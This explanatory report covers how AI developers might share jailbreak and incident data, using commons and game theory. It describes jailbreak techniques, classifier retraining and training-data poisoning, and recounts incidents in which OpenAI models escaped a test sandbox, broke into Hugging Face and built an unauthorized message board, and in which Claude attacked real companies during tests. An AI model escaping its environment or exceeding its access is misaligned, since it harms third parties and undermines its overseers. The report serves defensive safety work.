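# Governing shared jailbreak and incident data among AI developers

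## What is a restricted pool of jailbreak and incident data?

A restricted pool of jailbreak and incident data is an arrangement in which a defined group of large AI model developers shares what its members have learned from their models' failures. These include jailbreaks, in which people get past a model's training to refuse certain requests or its other protections against misuse, and incidents in which a model goes wrong without an attacker's help. Members may use one another's data under agreed rules and can exclude everyone else. One such pool belongs to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the companies signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to exchange safety data about the most advanced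 models.

Such exchange seems to be rare elsewhere. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a survey of how people report flaws in AI systems and what happens to the reports, found little evidence that developers pass these reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

### Jailbreaks, safeguards and incidents

A jailbreak is an input or technique that makes a model give help its safeguards should block. Suppose a bakery tells its website chatbot not to reveal a long list of trade secrets, including recipes, supplier prices and next month's discounts. If a customer gets the secret ingredient of the lemon cake by asking for it as a crossword clue, that is a narrow jailbreak, because the trick works for that request and perhaps one or two others. A universal jailbreak would be a paragraph of preamble that makes the chatbot reveal every secret on the list.

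*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, makes the same distinction. It counts a jailbreak as universal if the same added text works across many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. Narrow jailbreaks are easier to find. In testing of Anthropic's defences up to January 2026, attackers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, though narrow ones still turned up. In April, however, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

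A safeguard is any measure that stops misuse of a model. The bakery's chatbot has one in its instructions, and the bakery could add another by suspending customers who keep probing for recipes. A classifier is a safeguard that uses a smaller AI system to screen a model's inputs or outputs and block harmful ones. The bakery might use one to check each reply and block any that names the secret ingredient. Some classifiers instead check the model's activations, the internal calculations it makes between receiving a question and answering it. Large developers use several safeguards together, so a harmful request has to get past more than one, and a second developer will want to know which ones failed.

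An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a safety or security limit. If the bakery's chatbot emails the lemon cake recipe to the whole mailing list, that is an incident, whether or not anyone used a jailbreak to trick it. A near miss is an event that could have become a harmful incident but did not, such as when an employee notices that email in the outgoing queue and deletes it. A jailbreak is a method rather than an event, so a researcher may find one in the laboratory that nobody ever uses for harm. The definition of "incident" remains unsettled. The Frontier Model Forum gives no general definition and holds that the right scope depends on the regulatory setting, the category of risk and the capabilities of the system.

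### What a shared record contains

A full record of a jailbreak has about six parts, which differ a good deal in what they offer a defender and what they would reveal.

| Part of the record | What another developer can do with it | What exposure would cost |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt (the exact text) | Replay it against its own model | Anyone can copy it and use it at once |
| The model's output | Judge how harmful the help was | The text may itself contain dangerous instructions |
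| The technique in general terms | Build variants and train safeguards against the whole family | A skilled attacker can reconstruct a working prompt |
| Account indicators (traces of who did it) | Look for the same people among its own users | Private data escapes, and attackers learn to change accounts |
| The root cause | Check its own system for the same weakness | Outsiders see a weak point and perhaps confidential design details |
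| The fix | Copy or adapt the repair | Attackers learn what they now have to work around |

The exact prompt is usually the most dangerous part of the data, because using it takes no skill. CNAS proposes a scale for how widely a jailbreak has spread. It starts with a single sophisticated team and moves through less capable groups that share methods, with an openly published technique near the top and an openly published prompt at the top. The model's output can be more dangerous than the prompt when it concerns a subject such as a pathogen, because a patch can't retract text that has already leaked. Account indicators pose a different risk because they concern identifiable people, some of whom may be innocent.

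The risk of sharing a prompt also changes over time. A prompt that no longer works on any model is close to harmless, and sharing one that already circulates on public forums adds little risk. A record therefore needs to state which models have a fix and whether the jailbreak is already public. According to *FLARE-AI*, people who receive flaw reports said they rely on public status to decide what to handle first. Among the reporting forms in the survey, only those of CERT, a coordination body for software flaws, and of Google's bug-bounty programme include a question about it.

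Unlike jailbreak records, records of incidents and near misses often involve no attacker or prompt. In those cases, they are useful almost entirely for the sequence of events, the root cause and the fix, and exposing them may embarrass the company more than it helps anyone do harm.

A pool can give members different levels of access. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends anonymization, aggregation and access control, so that organizations can share details with trusted peers without revealing proprietary information about their models. For instance, all members might read the technique and the fix, while only a few named engineers at each company see the prompt.

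### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing, incident reporting and incident response by timing, direction and purpose, though discussions of AI safety often treat them as one activity. In information sharing, developers, researchers, governments and civil society continually exchange information with one another in anticipation of future risks. Incident reporting begins when an event meets a defined threshold, and it runs one way, from the company to a designated authority, generally because a law or an order requires it. Incident response means containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering, which is mainly the job of the affected developer's own technical, legal and security staff.

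A single event can lead to response, reporting and sharing. Suppose an attacker uses a jailbreak to get a model's help in breaking into a hospital's computers. The developer responds by suspending the accounts and tightening its classifiers. It reports the incident to the authority that the law names. It also shares the technique with rival developers so that they can test their own models. The recipient alone doesn't determine whether a disclosure is reporting or sharing, since a developer that tells a government agency about a worrying test result when no rule requires it to is also sharing information.

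The reasons for keeping the activities apart are practical. If joining a pool exposed members to reporting duties, they would share less. The loss would be greatest for near misses, since many fall below any sensible reporting threshold and a voluntary pool may be the only place where other developers would hear of them. A duty to report also does not by itself create the staff and procedures needed to act on reports. FMF's members are among the companies that would have to report, so they have an interest in keeping reporting duties narrow. But the argument about near misses is sound, because a company that had to notify a regulator of every anomaly would have a reason to record fewer of them.

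### Four kinds of goods

Economists sort goods by two tests. Can anyone keep outsiders from using the good? And does one party's use leave less for others? The second property goes by the name of subtractability, or rivalry. Hess and Ostrom (2007), in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, set out the four combinations:

- A private good, such as a doughnut, is easy to withhold, and whoever eats it leaves none for anyone else.
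- A club good (or toll good), such as a journal subscription, is easy to withhold from people who do not pay, but one subscriber's reading takes nothing from another's.
- A common-pool resource, such as an irrigation system, is hard to close to outsiders, and each user's share reduces what remains.
- A public good, such as a sunset, is open to all and no viewer uses it up.

Hess and Ostrom place most useful knowledge among the public goods. However, both tests are matters of degree, and their results can change. *The Ostroms and the Contestable Nature of Goods* (2020) stresses that whether anyone can exclude others from a good depends on existing technology and institutions, not on any inherent property of the good. For jailbreak data, the change can be quick. The pool is a club good while members keep it secret, but once somebody posts the prompts on the open internet, nobody can exclude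 attackers or defenders from them.

The safety a pool helps produce is a different good from the data inside it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that markets may supply too little AI safety because everyone enjoys the benefits while each company pays its own costs. A developer can hope to benefit from its rivals' efforts without matching them. Inside a pool, the same temptation is to free ride, or take data from the pool while contributing little or nothing.

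### Common property and open access

A restricted pool is a form of common property, which belongs to a group of co-equal owners who exclude everyone else. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop (1975), in *"Common Property" as a Concept in Natural Resources Policy*, objected that economists had confused common property with open access, where nobody owns a resource and anyone can take it. Fish on the high seas were open access in this sense. In a 1968 article, the biologist Garrett Hardin imagined herdsmen who each add cattle to a shared pasture until they ruin it. Many readers concluded that shared ownership must fail, but Hardin's story describes open access.

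Their evidence came from places where common property had worked. European villages typically let each owner graze only as many animals as he could feed from his own land at night and out of season. If this didn't protect the pasture, the villages set quotas, such as one horse, two cows, ten hogs and six geese. Alpine villages in Switzerland, Austria and southern Bavaria were still running successful grazing commons in the 1970s.

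The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who later won a Nobel prize for this work, divided ownership further. Her chapter in Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009) lists five rights: to enter a resource, take from it, manage it, exclude others from it, and sell or lease any of these rights. Many commons have lasted for generations although no member could sell a share. A study of inshore fisheries that she cites found that the right to exclude strengthened the fishers' ability to regulate and invest, while the right to sell was less essential than earlier writers had claimed. This distinction suits a jailbreak pool well, because its members need the power to exclude outsiders, but no single member should be free to pass the data on.

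### Why this resource is unusual

Open access is beneficial for most knowledge. Hess and Ostrom warn against applying fears about unrestricted use of land to information, because reading an article does not use it up. The same is true of jailbreak data only as long as the readers are defenders. A second developer can test its model against a prompt without weakening the first developer's protection. But if an attacker gets the prompt, defenders lose their head start, which gave the record much of its value. They can still repair their models, but they must now try to do so before the attacker uses the prompt.

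Adding a member to the pool doesn't leave less data for the others, as adding a boat to a fishing village leaves each boat a smaller share of the catch, but it can make the data harder to keep secret. Suppose, for illustration, that each member has a 2% chance of leaking the data in a given year and that the risks are independent. The chance of at least one leak in a year among *n* members is then 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, or about 11% for six members and 45% for thirty. However, each new member may also bring data that the others lack.

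The other danger is that developers contribute too little. Frischmann, Madison and Strandburg (2014), in *Governing Knowledge Commons*, explain the standard worry that when a good is expensive to make and cheap to copy, producers expect others to capture its value and so make less of it. American newspapers had this problem because a local paper could not afford to cover every story its readers wanted, and rivals could easily copy the stories it did report. They responded by forming the Associated Press, a non-profit cooperative whose members supplied stories and used those supplied by others. A jailbreak pool depends on the same exchange, except that developers have to keep what they take secret, whereas the newspapers printed it.

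The pool can still be overused in one way, by taking up too much of people's time. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, points out that copying a dataset does not diminish it, but that curating, documenting and hosting it takes work that somebody has to do. The Frontier Model Forum likewise warns that broad mandates can overwhelm participants with low-value reports. Careless contributors can use up the limited hours that engineers have for reading reports.

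### Ostrom's eight principles

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared shared resources that communities had sustained for long periods with others that had failed. She first looked for specific rules that the successes had in common and found none. At a more general level she found eight regularities, which she called design principles:

1. Clear boundaries define the resource and the people who may use it.
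2. Benefits are proportional to costs, and the rules fit local conditions.
3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors check the resource and its users, and they are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Sanctions are graduated, so that penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious rule-breaking.
6. Members can resolve conflicts quickly, cheaply and locally.
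7. Governments give at least minimal recognition to the group's right to make its own rules.
8. In larger systems, small organizations nest inside bigger ones.

The principles have held up fairly well. Ostrom's chapter in Ingram and Hong describes a review of 33 papers by other scholars that tested them, of which 24 were moderately or highly supportive, four were neutral and five were negative. One of the amendments critics proposed was that the first principle should also require users to be able to defend the resource against outsiders, since many projects had drawn a boundary on paper that nobody could enforce. That amendment seems essential for a pool of secrets, because a list of members doesn't protect the data if the members' computers are easy to break into.

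It is less certain whether the principles suit knowledge. They came from small, homogeneous communities, and Hess and Ostrom left their application to knowledge for further research. Frischmann and colleagues took up the question. They defined a commons as institutionalized sharing of any resource among members of a community, and they collected case studies. *The Knowledge Commons Framework* (Strandburg, Frischmann and Madison, 2017) builds on that work and lists several ways knowledge differs from forests and fish. Some of these differences change what a jailbreak pool must do to follow the principles.

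A jailbreak record exists only after somebody has found the flaw, tested it and written it up, whereas fish breed without the fishers' help. Rules on proportion in a jailbreak pool therefore have to set a minimum that each member contributes, while in a fishery they mostly limit how much each member takes.

Only secrecy, contracts and access controls separate a pool from the outside world, so its boundaries are also more artificial than a valley's. When a village bars a herdsman, his cows leave the pasture, but an expelled company still knows everything it has read. Expulsion therefore protects only future data, and the decision to admit a member matters more than it would in a village.

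Developers form a pool for a purpose and choose its members, whereas villagers share a pasture because they live beside it. The pool's knowledge can help outsiders without the members losing any of its content, so members also have to keep deciding how much to share, for instance with smaller developers whose models have the same flaws.

Success is also harder to recognize. The legal scholar Dan Cole writes in a chapter of the volume by Frischmann and colleagues that long-run sustainability is a widely accepted goal for natural resources, while measures of success for knowledge commons are likely to be far more contested. A fishery that still has fish after a century has plainly done well, but a jailbreak pool could last for years while its members contributed nothing the others could use.

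## How much do developers gain from each other's data?

A developer gains from a rival's jailbreak record when using it takes less effort than finding the flaw alone. Finding a flaw can take a lot of skilled work. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on an early version of its classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight. Those four needed an average of about 50 hours each, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), and the company was offering outsiders up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. Another developer given one of the four methods could have avoided that effort if the method also worked on its own model.

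### From a shared jailbreak to a classifier

For example, a bakery's chatbot might reveal the secret ingredient of its lemon cake when a customer asks for it as a crossword clue. A florist hears about the trick and wants to protect its own chatbot, which has access to the prices the florist pays its suppliers.

The florist first reproduces the attack by trying the crossword trick on its own chatbot with several different secrets, to learn whether the trick works there and how widely. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) automated this step. Its software separates a trick from the harmful question it carries, attaches the trick to other questions already known to be harmful, and checks whether the model answers them.

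The florist next has a language model describe the trick and write hundreds of new versions, each aimed at a different secret, because a classifier trained on a single example may learn to recognize only that wording. Peng, Michael and colleagues call this proliferation in *Rapid Response* (2024), and they generated 1,000 variants for each jailbreak strategy they studied.

The florist then trains its classifier on the variants, together with harmless requests. These should include real crossword clues, because if every clue in the training data is an attack, the classifier will also block a customer who wants a six-letter spring flower for a crossword. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Sangfor handles this problem in a classifier it sells. For each new threat, Sangfor's system generates about 4,000 examples, roughly half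 of them harmless, and some of the harmless ones are designed to resemble the attack. Some defenses take fewer resources than retraining, such as a filter that looks for telltale patterns of text, but in the tests by Peng and colleagues these worked less well when an attacker altered the trick.

Before the new classifier goes live, the florist measures how many fresh attacks it blocks and how many harmless requests it blocks by mistake. Even a low rate of mistakes can matter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's system refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19, and needed 23.7% more computation. At a million conversations a day, the same rate would mean 3,800 extra refusals. The mistakes can also fall mostly on one group of users. When Anthropic retrained a classifier on variants of known jailbreaks, the share of harmless advanced biology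 questions it blocked in one test set rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The company thought that training on more harmless biology examples would probably fix this.

Deployment, the last step, is often the slowest. Anthropic reported that it could build a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one to two hours, but that deploying it sometimes took days. If a jailbreak exposes a fundamental weakness, the company expects to need weeks or months to develop a new defence. Sangfor's system adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. With turnaround times like these, a developer that learns of a jailbreak a month late has probably lost far more time to the delay than the repair will take.

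### How far a few examples go

Classifiers can do badly against kinds of attack they have never seen. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), Meta's LlamaGuard classifier caught 72% of 100 plainly harmful requests. When researchers disguised the requests in three ways that were new to the classifier, the rate fell to 50%, 20% and 12%.

Peng and colleagues tested how much of this gap a handful of examples could close. They used six jailbreak strategies on three language models and gave the defence one successful example of each strategy. The best classifier, trained on variants generated from these examples, cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of altered versions of the strategies, which simulated attackers adapting to the defence, by a factor of more than 15. Wrongful refusals rose only slightly.

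Much of the improvement came from the variants. When the classifier trained only on repeated copies of the observed examples, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with 1.3% when it had 1,000 variants per strategy. The first record of a new technique therefore adds far more to a shared pool than the fiftieth, since the recipient can generate most of the others.

These were laboratory attacks on 2024 models. Anthropic later ran a harder test on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break its classifiers. It split the prompts by date, trained a classifier on variants of the earlier half, and tested it on the later half. The attackers' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. This is good evidence that training on past attacks helps block later ones, although both halves came from attempts on one company's system.

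Sangfor's approach is closer to a pool, because its staff collect new techniques from customers, recent papers and security forums as well as from their own testers. Over two months, its system closed 14 of 15 new threats without engineers taking over. However, the system needs a description of the technique and at least 30 examples, which is more than Peng and colleagues required. None of these tests trained one frontier developer's classifier on another's confidential records, so the size of the gain from a pool can only be inferred.

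Shared examples can also harm the classifiers trained on them. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can corrupt a retrained classifier by planting doctored jailbreaks among the examples. Tampering with only 1% of the training data made the classifier block up to 100% of a chosen type of harmless request, or miss up to 96% of jailbreaks that carried a hidden signal. A developer that trains on its own data also runs this risk, but in a shared pool, one member that accepts examples carelessly could corrupt every member's classifiers.

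### The same attacks on four models

Developers gain more from sharing if some can already block attacks that others cannot. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measured such differences in the summer of 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) combined 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, into 1,500 attacks. Software drew 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester picked the other 500.

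They tested the attacks on 360 harmful requests, divided equally among five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it obtained harmful help on at least 75% of the requests in one domain. Testing every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain, then tried those that passed on 24 more, and ran only those that passed again on the full 72.

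| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Total | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |

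More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks. Many of these 385 jailbreaks share most of their ingredients, so the model has fewer than 385 separate weaknesses. The expert's choices did best in the same domains as the random ones, so the expert seems to have exploited known weak points more effectively without finding new ones. Timm and colleagues made a second cost estimate that discounts near-duplicates and assumes the attacker runs a cheap screen before testing in full. Depending on the domain, it is between $102 and $206 for Grok and between $307 and $581 for Gemini. Biology is the exception, because random search found no universal jailbreak there for either model. All the figures assume the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

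The results strongly suggest that some companies have defences that others lack. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that every weakness found belongs to a known class of attack against which defences already exist. Some developers screen inputs and outputs and also check the model's internal activations, or its reasoning before it answers. The two strongest models had benefited from more than a year of work on such layers of defence.

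The gap also affects people who never use the weaker models. An attacker whom Claude refuses can try GPT, then Gemini, then Grok. If one of them complies, the other refusals have done little beyond delaying the attacker and giving developers a few more chances to catch him. If the four models are equally capable, improving the safeguards on the third-best defended would then help the public much less than improving those on the worst. This limits how much a pool of well-defended companies can benefit anyone else.

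It is much less clear that a shared pool of jailbreaks would have closed the gap. The techniques were already public, and so were descriptions of the defences. Google is also part of the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement, while SpaceXAI is not. Google's model nevertheless had 249 universal jailbreaks, while two other members' models had none. Perhaps Google had not spent enough on its safeguards, or was more worried about blocking legitimate users. FAR.AI's test can't distinguish between these explanations, but sharing secret jailbreak prompts would not have helped with either. Unpublished knowledge about running a classifier might have helped, such as which harmless examples keep wrongful refusals down.

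Well-defended developers would learn almost nothing from the attacks in FAR.AI's collection. They need the rare attacks that beat strong safeguards, and the test left out the most relevant kind, in which the attacker keeps adjusting to the model's answers. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, although the UK AI Security Institute had found one in April. OpenAI may have improved its safeguards in between, but the different results are a reason not to treat a zero in the table as proof of safety.

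### What Anthropic learned from OpenAI's incident

Unlike jailbreak data, incident data may not contain an attack that developers can build into a classifier. In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their hacking ability. The environment should have had no internet access, but the models got online through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to the test, as OpenAI (2026) explained in its first statement.

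Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing which model had caused it. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI connected the activity to its own test on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar incidents. The search began on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic's model Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organizations.

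In all three cases Claude was doing an exercise that required it to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the environment. In one case Claude attacked a real company whose website shared the fictional company's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the third it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three victims before publishing its account, and neither had noticed the attack.

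This is probably the clearest example so far of one developer's incident revealing another's. Anthropic needed only a general warning that models might be getting out of supposedly sealed tests. OpenAI did not publish its detailed account until late August, and the technical causes differed. OpenAI's models had exploited a new software flaw, while Claude used a connection that someone had left open. If OpenAI had privately shared only the details of the flaw, Anthropic might have checked for it, found nothing and stopped there.

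Other developers could also use the full account to look for impossible tasks in their own tests and give their models an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces part of the trouble to tasks that the models could not solve and rarely gave up on. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed on an unauthorized message board they had built. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Since the review, it has added explicit limits in the instructions, checks that the environment is sealed, and monitoring that can intervene during a test.

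The episode is weaker evidence for a restricted pool than for sharing in general. OpenAI told everyone, and the publicity may have been part of the reason Anthropic acted within two days. Anthropic might have taken longer to act on a confidential note to a few engineers. A team at OpenAI had already seen models using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, about eight weeks before Anthropic began its review. A warning to other developers then could have prompted the same search much sooner. But the people at OpenAI who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp what the message board meant, so the company could not easily have warned its rivals.

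### When another firm's data helps less

A jailbreak that works on one model often fails on another. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that success on a second model depends on how strong the jailbreak was against the first and how similarly the two models represent text internally. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) describes attacks developed on openly available models as unreliable against commercial ones. In FAR.AI's test, some techniques helped against both Grok and Gemini in every domain, while the effect of others varied by model or domain.

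When a shared attack fails on the recipient's model, the recipient has usually lost only the effort of testing it. The record may still be worth training on, because attackers adapt techniques too. FAR.AI rewrote most of the public methods it used because it expected developers to have already blocked the exact prompts in circulation. If that is right, a pool that exchanges only exact prompts will mostly give its members attacks that will soon stop working, so members need the general technique as well.

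How much a developer gains from shared data also depends on how its safeguards and policies differ from those of the company that shared it. An attack that gets past one company's input classifier may fail at a second company that also monitors the model's reasoning. The second company then learns that one of its layers may be weak, but not that its users are in danger. Companies also prohibit different things. One of Sangfor's customers, a bank, wanted to block requests for help with gambling, which another business might reasonably allow. A developer that trains on a rival's examples without checking them against its own policy can block customers it meant to serve.

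Records also lose value as they age. Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own judgements about recent traffic kept the miss rate low without new human labels. This worked because the jailbreaks, all written by people, changed gradually, and it would fail against a completely new kind of jailbreak.

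A developer with plenty of traffic can therefore keep up with slow change on its own and invent attacks to train on. *DARWIN* (2026) trained a classifier on attacks from a system that keeps devising new ones, and the classifier caught 95% of unsafe content on average across nine sets of tests. Another version of a familiar trick adds little to what a developer can learn this way, so a rival's records are most useful when they contain something neither method would have found.

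More data is not always better, either. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed another set of tests with internet access. Anthropic found this set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organization, and with it a fourth incident, from January. The wider search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. If a company can overlook an incident in its own files for seven months, a rival that received the same files without an explanation would be unlikely to find it. A page describing what happened, how somebody noticed and where else to look would help the rival more than the logs.

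## Why would rivals share, and why would they hold back?

A developer that writes up a jailbreak or an incident for a shared pool does the work, while most of the benefit goes to its rivals. Companies have faced the same problem with computer attacks since 1998, when the US government began encouraging each industry to set up an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), where members exchange information about breaches. Economists have since built several models of when such companies share.

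### The costs of contributing

Staff time is probably the smallest cost of sharing, but no contributor can avoid it. Somebody has to document the flaw in the pool's format, remove confidential details and answer questions. The engineers who understand a new jailbreak well enough to describe it are often busy fixing it. *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) counts this staff time among the costs of sharing, along with lost reputation and lost business.

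Embarrassment can be a stronger deterrent to sharing. A developer that advertises how well its model withstands outside testing won't like telling rivals that someone jailbroke it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that this gives companies a reason to understate how serious a jailbreak is. Both write as frustrated participants who have reported jailbreaks to developers.

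A record can also reveal product plans. If it describes a jailbreak of a model still in testing, rivals learn that the model exists and something about what it can do. Even a record about a released model may show how its safeguards fit together. The developer can delete such details, but a recipient may need them to understand the root cause.

Developers may hold back because the data they share could leak. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes two cases involving CERT, an organization that handles reports of software flaws. In January 2003, the security company Next Generation Software Services cut ties with CERT, accusing it of passing the company's flaw reports to outsiders, including potential competitors. In the other case, a hacker intercepted CERT's documents about a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details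 to a public mailing list.

### Fear of liability

A written record may also be used as evidence in court. Someone who sues a company for negligence generally has to show that it failed to take reasonable care, and a dated description of the flaw helps to show that the company knew about the danger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that this could deter developers from documenting the risks of their models. Sharing the record increases the contributor's risk, because its rivals then have copies. Recipients take on risk too, because a company that reads about a jailbreak and doesn't fix its own model can no longer say that it didn't know.

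It is hard to tell how much of developers' silence this fear explains. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The company may have wanted to avoid creating a record, but an understaffed safety team could have produced the same result. There is better evidence that developers worry about liability in general. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI, although the company backed away from the bill after public criticism. Anthropic lobbied against it.

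Ignoring an outsider's report gives a company limited protection, since the outsider keeps a copy and can prove when he sent it. The fear should therefore matter more for flaws that a company's own staff discover, including most near misses, because nobody else knows about them.

### The benefits of contributing

The most direct benefit of sharing is getting other members' data, if they share theirs in return. A contributor may also help prevent a scandal at another company that would damage the whole industry, and it may gain standing with governments.

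Government pressure can be a strong motive to share. In June 2026, the US government cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, over an alleged narrow jailbreak that helped with hacking. Anthropic then opened a reporting programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of that model. The programme allows researchers who report a flaw to tell other affected developers about it. Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons still forbids disclosure without the company's consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the weapons risks are hardly less severe. But a confidential pool makes it difficult for a company to get credit from a government, because the government can't easily see what the company contributes.

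### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers each hold a jailbreak record that would help the other. On an arbitrary scale, sharing a record leaves its owner 2 points worse off and the recipient 5 points better off. Each developer decides without knowing what the other will do.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gains 3, B gains 3 | A loses 2, B gains 5 |
| **A withholds** | A gains 5, B loses 2 | Both get 0 |

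If B shares, A gains 5 by withholding and only 3 by sharing. If B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding and loses 2 by sharing. A is better off withholding in both cases, and so is B, so they both withhold and gain nothing, although each would have gained 3 if both had shared. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Naghizadeh and Liu use it to model companies that share security information. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* applies the same payoffs to the evolution of cooperation, writing *c* for what the donor loses and *b* for what the recipient gains.

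Developers keep finding new jailbreaks, however, so they can play this game many times. Suppose that both share until one of them withholds, after which neither ever shares again. Let *w* be the weight a developer gives to next period's payoffs relative to this period's, so that at *w* = 0.4 a gain of 10 next month is worth 4 today. Sharing forever is then worth

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 / (1 − *w*).

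Withholding is worth 5 now and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good when 3 / (1 − *w*) ≥ 5, which means *w* ≥ 0.4. In general, sharing is at least as good when (*b* − *c*) / (1 − *w*) ≥ *b*, which means *w* ≥ *c*/*b*, where *c* is the cost and *b* is the benefit.

For two companies that expect to exchange records every month for years, *w* would easily exceed 0.4. At *w* = 0.9, sharing is worth 30 and withholding only 5. But *w* also depends on whether the exchange will continue. *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* defines *w* as the probability that the two players meet again. That probability would be low for a developer that expected to leave the pool, or to pull so far ahead that its rivals' data became useless.

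The threshold also assumes that each developer notices immediately when the other withholds. If noticing took a year, the developer that withheld could collect 5 a month for that year, and the monthly weight needed to sustain sharing would rise to about 0.93. Even two patient developers may never start sharing, because neither gains by going first if each expects the other to withhold.

Adding members makes sharing look easier than it is. Naghizadeh and Liu extend the game to any number of companies, each of which gains from every other company that shares. With six members and the same numbers, each gains 5 × 5 − 2 = 23 when all share, and a lone withholder gains 25. The threshold falls to 2/25, or 0.08, because the withholder risks losing five partners to save 2. But the lower threshold holds only if the other five would respond by no longer sharing with one another. They would still gain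 18 each if they continued, so the threat isn't very believable unless they can exclude the withholder alone. Members' records may also overlap, in which case the sixth contribution adds less than the first.

### When a rival's scandal hurts everyone

Now suppose that sharing also spares the sharer 3 in losses from a scandal at the other company. A's payoffs become:

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
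| **A shares** | 6 | 1 |
| **A withholds** | 5 | 0 |

Sharing is now better by 1 whatever B does, so neither developer needs patience or a threat of punishment to share. This holds whenever the spared loss exceeds the cost of sharing. A smaller spared loss still makes sharing easier to sustain in repeated play. If it were 1 instead of 3, the threshold would fall from 0.4 to 0.2.

Naghizadeh and Liu point out that a company may also keep quiet about how to stop an attack in the hope that a competitor's customers will switch to it. If helping the rival costs the sharer another 2 in lost business, the threshold rises to 0.8.

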